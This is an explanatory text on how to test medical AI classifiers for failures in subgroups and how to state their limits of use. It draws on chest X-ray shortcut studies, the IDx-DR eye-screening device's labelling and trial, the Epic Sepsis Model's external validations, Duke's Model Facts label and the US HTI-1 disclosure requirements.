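The simplest method is to list the conditions that will occur in use and then combine them. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, the list might include three positions (standing, sitting and lying down), three sizes of collapse, five types of X-ray machine, whether the patient has a drain, and whether the patient has a broken rib. That makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 180 combinations, and few hospitals have enough patients to test them all. Fifteen well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of conditions, but they can miss a failure that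 needs three conditions at once, such as a small collapse in a patient who is lying down and has no drain. Developers of automated vehicles combine conditions into test scenarios in a similar way, but they can stage the rare ones.

A list contains only what its author thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also point out that new treatments can make it obsolete.

The next step is to score each subgroup separately, with a measure that fits how people will use the system. The same team examined a hip fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. The classifier found 98% of all fractures, but only 91% of one uncommon type and 90% of the subtle fractures. The AUCs for these groups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so a tester who compared only AUCs would have missed the problem.

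Separate scores require someone to label the images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that an AI coding agent designed and that was trained in 30 minutes on one graphics card. It found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall, so the researchers used it to label other collections. The detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) was weaker, with an AUC of 0.84 on only 60 test images. The researchers discarded every image on which it was unsure, which may have removed the faint or half-hidden tubes.

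Labelling errors can make a classifier look better than it is on a group where it performs poorly. For example, a test set might contain 100 collapsed lungs, 80 with drains and 20 without, of which the classifier finds 99% and 85% respectively, as above. If the labeller misses one drain in ten, eight of the easy cases go into the "no drain" group, and the classifier's score for that group rises from 85% to 89%.

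Testers can also perturb the inputs, which means changing them step by step until the classifier performs too poorly. For example, a tester might blur 500 X-rays a little more each time and record the point at which the classifier finds fewer than 90% of the collapsed lungs. A developer can use that result to state a limit, such as a minimum image resolution. Erasing the drains digitally would test for the shortcut directly. However, these tests cover only the changes the tester chooses, and a new X-ray machine may alter sharpness, contrast and noise together in a way nobody tried. Failing on an X-ray that no person could read also isn't much of a weakness, so a radiologist has to check that the altered images are still readable.

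### Ceilings and floors

Kelly and colleagues used small changes like these to build Humanity's First Exam, on which even the best models answered easy questions less consistently than their single-try scores suggested. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that have different names, wording or layout but the same logic. At least three out of four people solved each original.

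The researchers argue that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, what it can do at least once, and hide its floor, what it does every time. The top five models each gave at least one right answer out of sixteen in every family, so their ceilings were perfect. Their floors, the chance of getting all sixteen right, ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The failures were hard to predict from one variant to the next. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four variants. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models tested failed on the same variant, and the other three caused few errors. A tester who picked one of those four variants at random would have missed the problem three times out of four.

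### Searching for groups nobody has named

Software can search for groups of images on which the classifier does poorly, even when the groups aren't labeled. Typically, a neural network turns each test image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers. The software uses these numbers to sort the images into clusters and calculates the error rate in each. A person then looks at the worst clusters and tries to work out what the images in each have in common.

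Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version of this method on the X-rays of collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 84% of images in a cluster with few errors and 17% of images in a cluster with many. Anyone comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the drains. But on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the groups on which the team already knew the classifier did poorly.

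Later methods find more weaknesses. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) searched 22,281 X-rays for groups on which a classifier for enlarged hearts did badly. Most groups had an accuracy of around 90%, but the search consistently found some below 60%. Dividing the patients by recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other diseases, revealed no group that weak. The weak groups are hard to document because they did not match these attributes well, and a radiologist can't act on a warning about "cluster 11" until someone finds out what its images have in common.

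The search can also miss the cause of a failure. Training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as noise. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) argues that the network's own numbers may therefore hide the differences that make it fail. The paper instead groups X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, sometimes nearly twice as much. This suggests that the method finds real differences in performance, but also that chance alone would have produced at least half of the variation.

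Researchers often evaluate search methods on weak groups they already know. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for instance, checks how many of a method's ten highest-ranked images belong to a known group. A good score is only indirect evidence that the method will find unknown groups. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a person who confirms whether selected examples belong to a weak group, which helps give the group a meaning.

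Anyone who searches enough groups will find one that looks weak by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) guard against this by shuffling the group labels at random to see how large a gap chance can produce. They then check any larger gap on examples they had set aside. In one test, a language model got 65% of the questions wrong that required three lookups in a set of tables, and 7.5% of those that required one. The procedure easily confirmed this gap.

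In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, the procedure confirmed smaller real gaps, of 5 to 15 percentage points, less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to confirm it in about 80% of simulations. A search that finds nothing in a test set this size is therefore weak evidence that the system has no groups on which it performs poorly.

### Collecting failures from use

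Once a system is in use, its developer can collect the failures that users report. These can reveal conditions that nobody listed, but users mostly report the errors they can see. A radiologist spots a false alarm within minutes, while a missed collapsed lung looks like any other clear result until the patient gets worse or has another scan.

The developer can look for misses by asking a second radiologist to read some of the X-rays that the classifier cleared, but this is slow. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have an untreated collapsed lung, and the classifier finds 85% of them while raising a false alarm on half of the other X-rays. It clears 4,965 X-rays, 15 of them wrongly, so the second radiologist has to read about 330 on average to find one miss. A sample of 100 would contain no misses about three times out of four, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed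 no collapsed lungs.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean tests, a developer can write "under 1%", because a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 at most 5% of the time. Writing "under 0.1%" requires about 3,000 clean tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 tests supports only "under 1.6%".

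The rule applies to each subgroup separately. If a tester divides 300 clean tests equally among 15 subgroups, each subgroup has 20, and its failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

The tests also have to be independent. The collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used has an average of 3.6 X-rays per patient. If a classifier tends to succeed or fail on all of a patient's X-rays, 300 X-rays may count as little more than 82 independent tests, which raises the bound from 1% to 3.6%.

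Testing a language model by repeating questions has the same problem. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right 61% of the time, since 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The best five models in Humanity's First Exam were right about 97% of the time on average, but they got all sixteen right 86% of the time because their errors were concentrated on a few questions that they repeatedly got wrong. Asking an easy question 3,000 times therefore shows very little about how a model will do on the next question.

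Even with independent tests, the bound holds only for the conditions sampled, in the proportions sampled. Imagine a classifier that misses every collapsed lung in patients who are lying down, and is perfect otherwise. At the hospital that tests it, only 0.5% of patients with a collapsed lung are lying down. A random sample of 300 patients with a collapsed lung has a 22% chance of including none who are lying down. If that happens, the classifier makes no errors in the test and the developer writes "misses under 1%", which is true for that hospital. A trauma unit where half of these patients are lying down then buys the classifier, and it misses half of their collapsed lungs. Testing another 3,000 patients with a collapsed lung at the first hospital would almost certainly reveal some misses, but the overall miss rate would still be about 0.5%. The developer needs a separate sample of patients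 lying down.

### Repairing, stating or blocking

A developer who finds a weakness can repair the system, state the limit in its documentation, or block the inputs on which it fails.

The drain problem appears to be fixable. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial product trained to recognise 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Its AUC for ordinary collapsed lungs was 0.981, and it was not meaningfully worse for patients without drains. The largest drop was for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups that had no label in training. This fits the idea that labelling drains helped, although a collapsed lung is also harder to see when a patient is lying down. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 showed an ordinary collapsed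 lung without a drain. Even if the product had found all 65, its true miss rate for that group could have been as high as 4.5%.

Not every weakness can be fixed the same way. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the usual methods for improving a model's performance on a weak group assume that the developer knows, or can roughly identify, who belongs to it. A deployer of a general-purpose model can try giving it more time to reason. Kelly and colleagues found that this raised one Gemini model's chance of getting all sixteen answers right from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images.

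Stating a limit works only if users can act on it. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* states that its algorithm is "not intended to be relied upon to detect small pneumothoraces" (collapsed lungs). A radiologist cannot know that a collapse is small before finding it, but the statement is still useful because it means that a clear result does not rule out a small collapse. The paper accordingly proposes using the algorithm to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, and leaving the diagnosis to the radiologist.

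Blocking is more reliable than a warning if software can recognise the condition. The product that Seah and colleagues tested rejected 11 of 2,568 sets of X-rays as unsuitable, and the radiologists found no collapsed lungs in those 11. A developer could use a drain detector to block every X-ray without a drain, but the classifier would then examine only patients whose doctors have already treated them, which defeats its purpose. When a weakness covers most of the intended use, the developer has to repair the system or withdraw it. Blocking suits cases that users don't need the system to handle, such as X-rays of children in a product for adults.

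### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain answers

A developer can block some inputs with a simple rule, for example by checking the patient's age. Out-of-distribution detection is for inputs that no simple rule describes. It estimates how different an input is from the training data. One common method works like this:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and record the numbers in one of its last layers.
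2. Calculate the average and the spread of those numbers.
3. For each new image, measure how far its numbers are from the average, relative to the spread.
4. Set a threshold that, say, 99% of ordinary images pass, and send the rest to a person without a prediction.

This method should catch an X-ray of a knee. According to Halimi and colleagues, such methods catch stark outliers but struggle to detect subtle changes in how a hospital takes its X-rays, and those changes can also reduce accuracy. The method would help little with the drain problem, because an X-ray without a drain is ordinary. In the collection that Li and colleagues used, 89% of the patients without a collapsed lung had no drain.

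A system can also be right about an unusual input. When Halimi and colleagues pooled the X-rays with the oddest balance of detail, the classifier often did much worse on them, but for two diseases at one Spanish source it did better than average. False alarms can also outnumber correct rejections. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 X-rays are unsuitable, and the detector catches 15 of them. With the 99% threshold, it also rejects about 100 suitable ones, so about 87% of its rejections are mistakes. Staff who see this many false alarms every day may start to override the detector.

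Abstention relies on the system's confidence in its answer. A classifier might report a result only when it puts the chance of a collapsed lung below 5% or above 80%, and leave the rest to a radiologist. This works if the probabilities are well calibrated for every subgroup, but a shortcut can distort them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) studied a model trained on X-rays and text and found that, even among patients without a collapsed lung, average confidence was higher for those with a drain. If the lack of a drain lowers the estimate in the same way, an untreated collapse could score 3%, and the classifier would report no collapse instead of abstaining.

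Language models seldom abstain when they should. In Humanity's First Exam, models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But Humanity's First Exam did not check how often the models did this when they were right, so a deployer cannot yet treat such doubts as a sign of error.

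A developer can make any system look accurate by letting it abstain on most cases, so the error rate on the remaining cases means little by itself. Suppose a classifier receives X-rays of 100 untreated collapsed lungs, passes 20 to a radiologist, detects 68 and clears 12. The developer should report all three numbers, separately for patients without drains.

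## An eye-screening device and its authorised indications

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina's blood vessels. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening result without a doctor reading the image. Diabetic retinopathy is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, but the FDA (2018) noted in its press release that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. With IDx-DR, staff at a family doctor's practice can do the check. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the device as LumineticsCore and reports that it is in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

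The lender in the credit example could choose how to word its model's limits, but Digital Diagnostics has much less freedom. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, called its indications for use, and the regulation for this type of device lists warnings that the label must contain.

### The label, part by part

Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* permits health care providers to use the device to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. They may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera.

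The device should flag "more than mild" retinopathy, which means level 35 or higher on the research scale specialists use, or swelling in the central retina (macular oedema), in at least one eye. Levels 10 to 20 mean no retinopathy or a mild form, so a negative result doesn't mean that the retina is healthy. Patients with mild retinopathy and patients with none get the same advice, to come back in 12 months, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends.

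The age limit reflects missing evidence. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, records that the application used no existing clinical data to support use in children. For medical devices, the FDA generally counts patients as children up to and including age 21.

A patient counts as undiagnosed if she has had a clear eye examination or none at all. Once an eye doctor finds even mild retinopathy, she is outside the indications. The label also lists contraindications, circumstances in which nobody should use the device, but these include only more serious diagnoses, such as macular oedema and severe retinopathy. A clinic that checked only the contraindications would mistakenly screen a patient with diagnosed mild retinopathy.

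The other contraindications have different reasons behind them:

- Patients with blurred vision, floaters or lasting vision loss need an eye doctor immediately, so a screening test could only delay them.
- Patients who are sensitive to light, take drugs that make them so, or recently had light-activated eye treatment should not have their retinas photographed. The danger comes from the camera.
- Retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy, and the FDA explains that IDx-DR is not intended to evaluate rapidly progressive disease.
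- For patients who have had laser treatment, injections or surgery, neither the label nor the press release gives a reason. Such patients probably need a specialist anyway, and treatment may also change how the retina looks.

The device's indications exclude pregnant women because a correct negative result in March could be out of date by June, which would make the advice to return in 12 months dangerous. The device might read their photographs accurately, but a study showing this would not be enough to remove the limit, although a much shorter interval between tests might be.

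The label also warns users not to rely on the device to detect glaucoma or any other eye disease, and not to use it to diagnose diabetes. Another warning, that the device "will miss retinopathy in some cases", is as vague as those criticised earlier, although the company had exact figures for how often this happens.

### The trial behind the authorisation

For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The device's operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. After each test, a professional photographer used a different camera to take wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the device's result. IDx funded the trial,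 but an outside firm kept the software locked and held the results until the end.

Partway through the study, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed enough patients with retinopathy to measure how many the device would miss.

| Measure | Result | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with more than mild retinopathy whom the device flagged | 87.4% | 173 of 198 |
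| Specificity: share of other patients whom the device cleared | 89.5% | 556 of 621 |
| Share of patients with an expert grade for whom the device gave a result | 96.1% | 819 of 852 |

The paper's main figures differ slightly, at 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity, because they come from a statistical model. The model corrects specificity for the extra patients with poor blood sugar control.

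The device's measured sensitivity exceeded the 85% target, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so its true sensitivity could be below the target. In the formal test, the researchers only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. However, earlier studies of ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had found sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale.

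None of the 25 missed patients was at level 43 or above on the scale. The device flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. However, by the method in the previous section, 16 successes out of 16 support only the claim that the device misses under 17% of such patients.

In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct. A typical clinic should expect a lower percentage, because 24% of the patients analysed had more than mild retinopathy, a proportion raised partly by how the trial recruited. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the condition. At the paper's main figures, the device would flag 87 of them and about 84 of the other 900, so roughly half of its referrals would be false alarms. Those patients would have an unnecessary appointment, though the eye doctor should catch the mistake before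 any treatment.

### Matching the limits to the evidence

| Limit in the label | What the trial covered | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or older | Ages 22 to 84 | Younger patients untested |
| No diagnosed retinopathy | Only such patients | Diagnosed patients untested |
| Topcon NW400 only | Only this camera | Other cameras untested |
| No visual symptoms | Excluded patients with persistent symptoms | They need an eye doctor immediately |
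| Not pregnant | No separate results; pregnancy is not on the published list of exclusions | Disease may progress too quickly |
| No laser treatment, injections or eye surgery | Excluded these patients | None stated |
| No sensitivity to light | Excluded these patients | Risk from the camera |
| No other eye diseases | Incidental findings only | Device not designed to detect them |

The incidental findings support the warning about glaucoma. Eleven patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of the disease, and the device did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. These numbers are too small to give a reliable miss rate, but they show how a patient could receive a negative result and still need an eye doctor.

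The camera limit shows that removing an exclusion for an untested use can require a new study. Digital Diagnostics developed another version, LumineticsGo, for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study the company funded at eight primary care sites in 2023 to test this version.

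The trial also had gaps that the label does not list as limits. Nobody in it was older than 84, but a patient of 90 is within the indications. Only about 7% of participants had type 1 diabetes. Of the 819 patients analysed, twelve were Asian and three were American Indian or Alaskan Native. The researchers found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but with groups this small they could easily have missed one. They argue that the device looks for signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, that are the same in people of every race. That is a good reason to expect similar accuracy, but it is weaker evidence than test results from larger groups.

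### When the device gives no result

IDx-DR checks whether the photographs are good enough before it looks for disease. In the trial, the procedure worked like this:

1. The operator took two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the point of sharpest vision.
2. Separate detectors checked that the photographs showed the right area of the retina and that focus, colour balance and exposure were adequate. If not, the operator learned whether the problem was the field of view or the image quality.
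3. The operator could try up to three times.
4. If the third attempt failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times.
5. If those attempts also failed, the device reported "insufficient quality" and gave no result about disease.

About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops. Of the 852 patients with an expert grade, 33 received no result.

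Ten of the 33 patients who got no result had more than mild retinopathy, so a clinic cannot take a missing result as a sign that a patient is free of the disease. If it sent all 33 home, the share of diseased patients it caught would fall to 173 of 208, or 83%. If it referred them all, the share would rise to 183 of 208, or 88%. The label therefore tells clinics to retest or refer such patients immediately, and warns that a patient who gets no result even with widened pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract.

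The researchers could not analyse patients who lacked a device result or, in 40 cases, an expert grade. This excluded 29% of patients whose lens was cloudy or impossible to grade, compared with 5% of the rest. It also excluded 13% of Black patients (34 of 265), compared with 6% of white patients (34 of 557). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the patients they analysed and those they did not. But in a simple comparison of Black and white patients, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a thousand. The published counts don't separate the device's failures from the missing expert grades, so the device may not be responsible for the gap. A maker could settle this by publishing the share of "no result" answers for each group.

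In 2022 the company replaced the software that checks image quality and tested the new version on the trial's old photographs. According to the FDA's summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the new version accepted the first photographs of slightly more patients (65% instead of 63%) but accepted slightly fewer patients in the end (95.2% instead of 96.4%). Sensitivity and specificity barely changed.

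This quality check is technical enforcement, like the lender's eligibility check, but it covers only a small part of the label. According to the FDA's summary, the analysis requires only the photographs. The software therefore has no record of whether the patient is 19, pregnant or already diagnosed, so staff have to ask. A short form on the clinic's computer could require these answers before the software accepts any photographs.

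### What the indications bind

Indications for use mainly restrict the maker. In its letter about the 2022 version, the FDA allows Digital Diagnostics to market the device because it is equivalent to an earlier one "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". To advertise it for teenagers, the company would first have to give the FDA evidence for that use. The special rules for this type of device also require a training programme, a warning against screening for other diseases, and a summary of the device's performance with confidence intervals.

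US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device on their own patients in ways the FDA has not authorised, which is called off-label use. For example, a paediatrician could scan a 19-year-old with IDx-DR, but she could face a malpractice claim if a wrong result harmed the patient.

The usual argument for this freedom is that a doctor can judge what is best for a particular patient. This is less convincing for IDx-DR, because the device is for practices where nobody may be able to read a retinal photograph. The paediatrician can judge well whether to scan the patient, but she may be unable to tell whether the result is right. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker also takes on contractual liability that would otherwise fall on clinicians, an arrangement the paper calls exceptional. A clinic should check whether its contract covers off-label use before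 relying on this protection.

### Use outside the label

Clinics have good reasons to screen younger patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. However, in the IDx-DR trial, specificity was higher in patients over 65 than in younger ones. Abràmoff and colleagues think the likely cause is a shiny membrane in younger people's eyes, which the software can mistake for deposits caused by macular oedema. If they are right, teenagers may get more false alarms than the adults in the trial did.

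Good figures on how often clinics use AI devices off-label are hard to find, and regulators have been looking for them too. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency asked for evidence on how to monitor whether AI products "are used according to their intended purpose" in its *Regulation of AI in Healthcare information and questions*. The US FDA asked for comments in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

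For now, much of the discussion rests on expert opinion. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports what companies, clinicians, regulators and others said in February 2026 about medical products based on large language models. Participants saw off-label use as a significant concern. They thought disclaimers offered too little protection and wanted makers to build restrictions into their products. But they noted that if a regulated product refuses a question, a patient can put it to a general-purpose model that has no such restriction. Some suggested that outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors", since patients may not know what a product is for. That would work poorly for a missed case of retinopathy, which a family doctor might not notice for years.

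Better descriptions of the people in a trial would help doctors who are considering off-label use, as well as those who stay within the label. The FDA found that IDx-DR's full labelling contained a complete summary of the trial, its patients and its results. The company's web page of indications and warnings contains no performance figures. A few sentences would fill the gap:

> We tested this device on 819 patients aged 22 to 84. It flagged 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 90% of the others. Only 12 of these patients were Asian, and about 7% of everyone enrolled had type 1 diabetes. Another 33 patients received no result, and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. Patients who receive no result should always be retested or referred.

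### Changes to the rules since 2025

The FDA has proposed a standard place for this kind of information. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) has a section on labelling, an example model card, and an example public summary of a device that includes a model card. The draft encourages makers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits relevant groups similarly, including by race, sex and age. The Congressional Research Service overview from June 2026 mentions final FDA guidance on planned software changes and on cybersecurity, but no final version of this draft. Even a final version would only recommend a model card, because FDA guidance is not binding.

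Some medical software doesn't need FDA-authorised indications. US law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria, which the law firm Covington summarises. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, must support or advise a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. IDx-DR fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs, and it is meant to work without the expert review that the fourth requires. The status of predictive tools inside health-record software is less clear.

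The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. The previous version, from 2022, treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It does not define "clinically appropriate", so a developer has some discretion to decide that its product needs no authorisation. The agency presented the revision as focused on AI, but according to Covington the guidance doesn't address AI.

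UK law uses the term "intended purpose". The MHRA's workshop report explains this as the maker's official claims about what a device does, who should use it, in what clinical setting, and how its output should influence decisions. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published 44 recommendations on 10 September, and the government accepted them all on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

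Several of the commission's recommendations affect how well users can follow a device's intended purpose. The trade publication HTN reports that the commission called for user-centred design and more transparency for people who use devices. In *Our response to the national commission recommendations*, HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, welcomes the recommendation that the MHRA advise makers on human factors, meaning how people actually use equipment. The maker of a device like IDx-DR could follow such advice by watching whether busy staff remember to ask about pregnancy before they take the first photograph.

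## Hospital prediction tools and the US disclosure rule repealed in 2026

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals try to detect it with the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert inside the health-record software they buy from Epic. The model recalculates each patient's risk throughout the stay, using data that staff have already entered. Unlike the maker of IDx-DR, Epic put its model into hospitals without FDA-authorised indications for use.

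Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
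| All hospitalisations | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations. About seven in eight alerts were false, and many of the correct ones added little because doctors had already started treatment. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model identified, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

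### What hospitals knew about the model

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or hospitals.

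Hospitals assign billing codes after the fact, mostly to cases that a doctor recognised. A model tested against those codes is therefore not penalised for missing a case that doctors also missed. If the test counts scores from late in the stay, a high score that appeared after the doctor ordered antibiotics may also count as a correct prediction. To interpret Epic's AUC, a hospital needed to know how the test defined a case and when the scores it counted were produced.

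Wong and colleagues noted that little about the model's performance was public and that no independent team had published a validation before theirs. Hospitals also had limited information about other tools. In August 2022 California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they bought. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), many replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models.

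After the Michigan study, a usable statement of limits for the model might have read:

> In a test at one university hospital, this model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised about seven false alarms for each case it found. Our own tests gave better results, but we counted a case as sepsis only if the hospital had billed for it. Hospitals should test the model on their own patients before turning on the alerts. Clinicians should never take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient does not have sepsis.

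### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first was a regression model with fixed coefficients, so a given heart rate added the same amount to the score in every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second as a collection of decision trees trained on local data, with a clinical definition of sepsis as the outcome. These changes address two likely weaknesses of the first version, which defined sepsis by billing codes and was used in hospitals unlike those that supplied its training data.

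The new version of the sepsis model seems to rank patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but results varied widely between institutions, only a small share of alerts were correct, and the alert burden was high.

As with the eye-screening device, a model can have a good AUC and still raise many false alarms when few patients have the condition. The 2026 study recommends that hospitals test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false positives, and find ways to silence some alerts.

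The two studies took place in different hospitals, so the rise from 0.63 to at least 0.82 is not a clean measure of improvement. Across outside tests, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Studies also differ in how they evaluate the model. Many use each patient's highest score, so a patient who crosses the threshold once in a ten-day stay counts as flagged. Others evaluate every prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift. Developers who report an AUC for a model like this should say which method they used.

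If each hospital's version is trained on that hospital's patients, Epic cannot publish one performance figure that holds for all of them. Each hospital needs its own figures, and probably its own list of limits.

### Duke's one-page label

Duke University's hospital system had already tried writing such a document for one site. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label to inform clinicians how and when to use a model, and how and when not to. The label resembles product information on food and drugs. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, it includes the model's name, version and "locale", how the model calculates risk, its test results, directions for use, and warnings.

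The sample label covers Duke's own sepsis model, the basis of a tool called Sepsis Watch. It limits the model in several ways:

- The model is for adults in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital, where a nurse reviews each high-risk patient with a doctor.
- Its score is not a diagnosis and should not determine treatment.
- Nobody should use it in intensive care without further evaluation, because Duke did not train or test it on patients there.
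- It looks for the first episode of sepsis in a stay, so staff should not rely on it for later ones.
- Other hospitals should evaluate it on their own patients first.
- Staff should stop using it if clinicians doubt that it is useful, or if the data change so much that the model needs retraining.

The intensive-care entry usefully includes its reason, that the model is untested there. The last entry is also worth copying, because a model can become unsuitable even in the place it was built for, such as when a laboratory changes how it reports a test. Most statements of limits cover only the places where a system should not be used from the start.

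An earlier Duke fact sheet, for a model that predicts death in hospital, excludes uses that ordinary testing would not have ruled out. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* explains that staff should not use the model to decide who gets an intensive-care bed or to limit anyone's care. The model learned from patients who had received treatment, so a low predicted risk can mean that treatment usually works.

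The paper illustrates this with a model from a 2015 study that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Their risk was lower because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that used such predictions to assign beds might deny these patients that care. The model could be very accurate on past records and still be dangerous in this use, because the records come from a hospital that did not use it to assign beds.

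Duke had advantages that most hospitals lack. It set up a committee of administrators, doctors and nurses to monitor Sepsis Watch. It also built the tool itself, so the people who wrote the label had the training data and knew the emergency department. A hospital that buys a model depends on the vendor for most of this information, and in 2024 the US government tried to make vendors supply it.

### What the federal rule required

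The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all US acute-care hospitals outside the federal system use certified products. In January 2024 the office published a rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024), which added requirements for "decision support interventions", its term for software that helps with clinical decisions.

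From January 2025, certified software had to offer its users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that came with it. ONC arranged them in nine groups, from the developer's name and funding to the schedule for updates. Six attributes, in two of the groups, deal directly with limits of use. The sample entries below are for an invented sepsis alert.

| Group | What the developer had to describe | Sample entry |
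|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use | Prompts a nurse to examine a patient who may be developing sepsis |
| Purpose | Intended patients | Adults on general wards |
| Purpose | Intended users | Ward nurses and doctors |
| Purpose | Intended role in the decision | Supports a clinician's judgement; does not start treatment |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid | Children; patients in intensive care |
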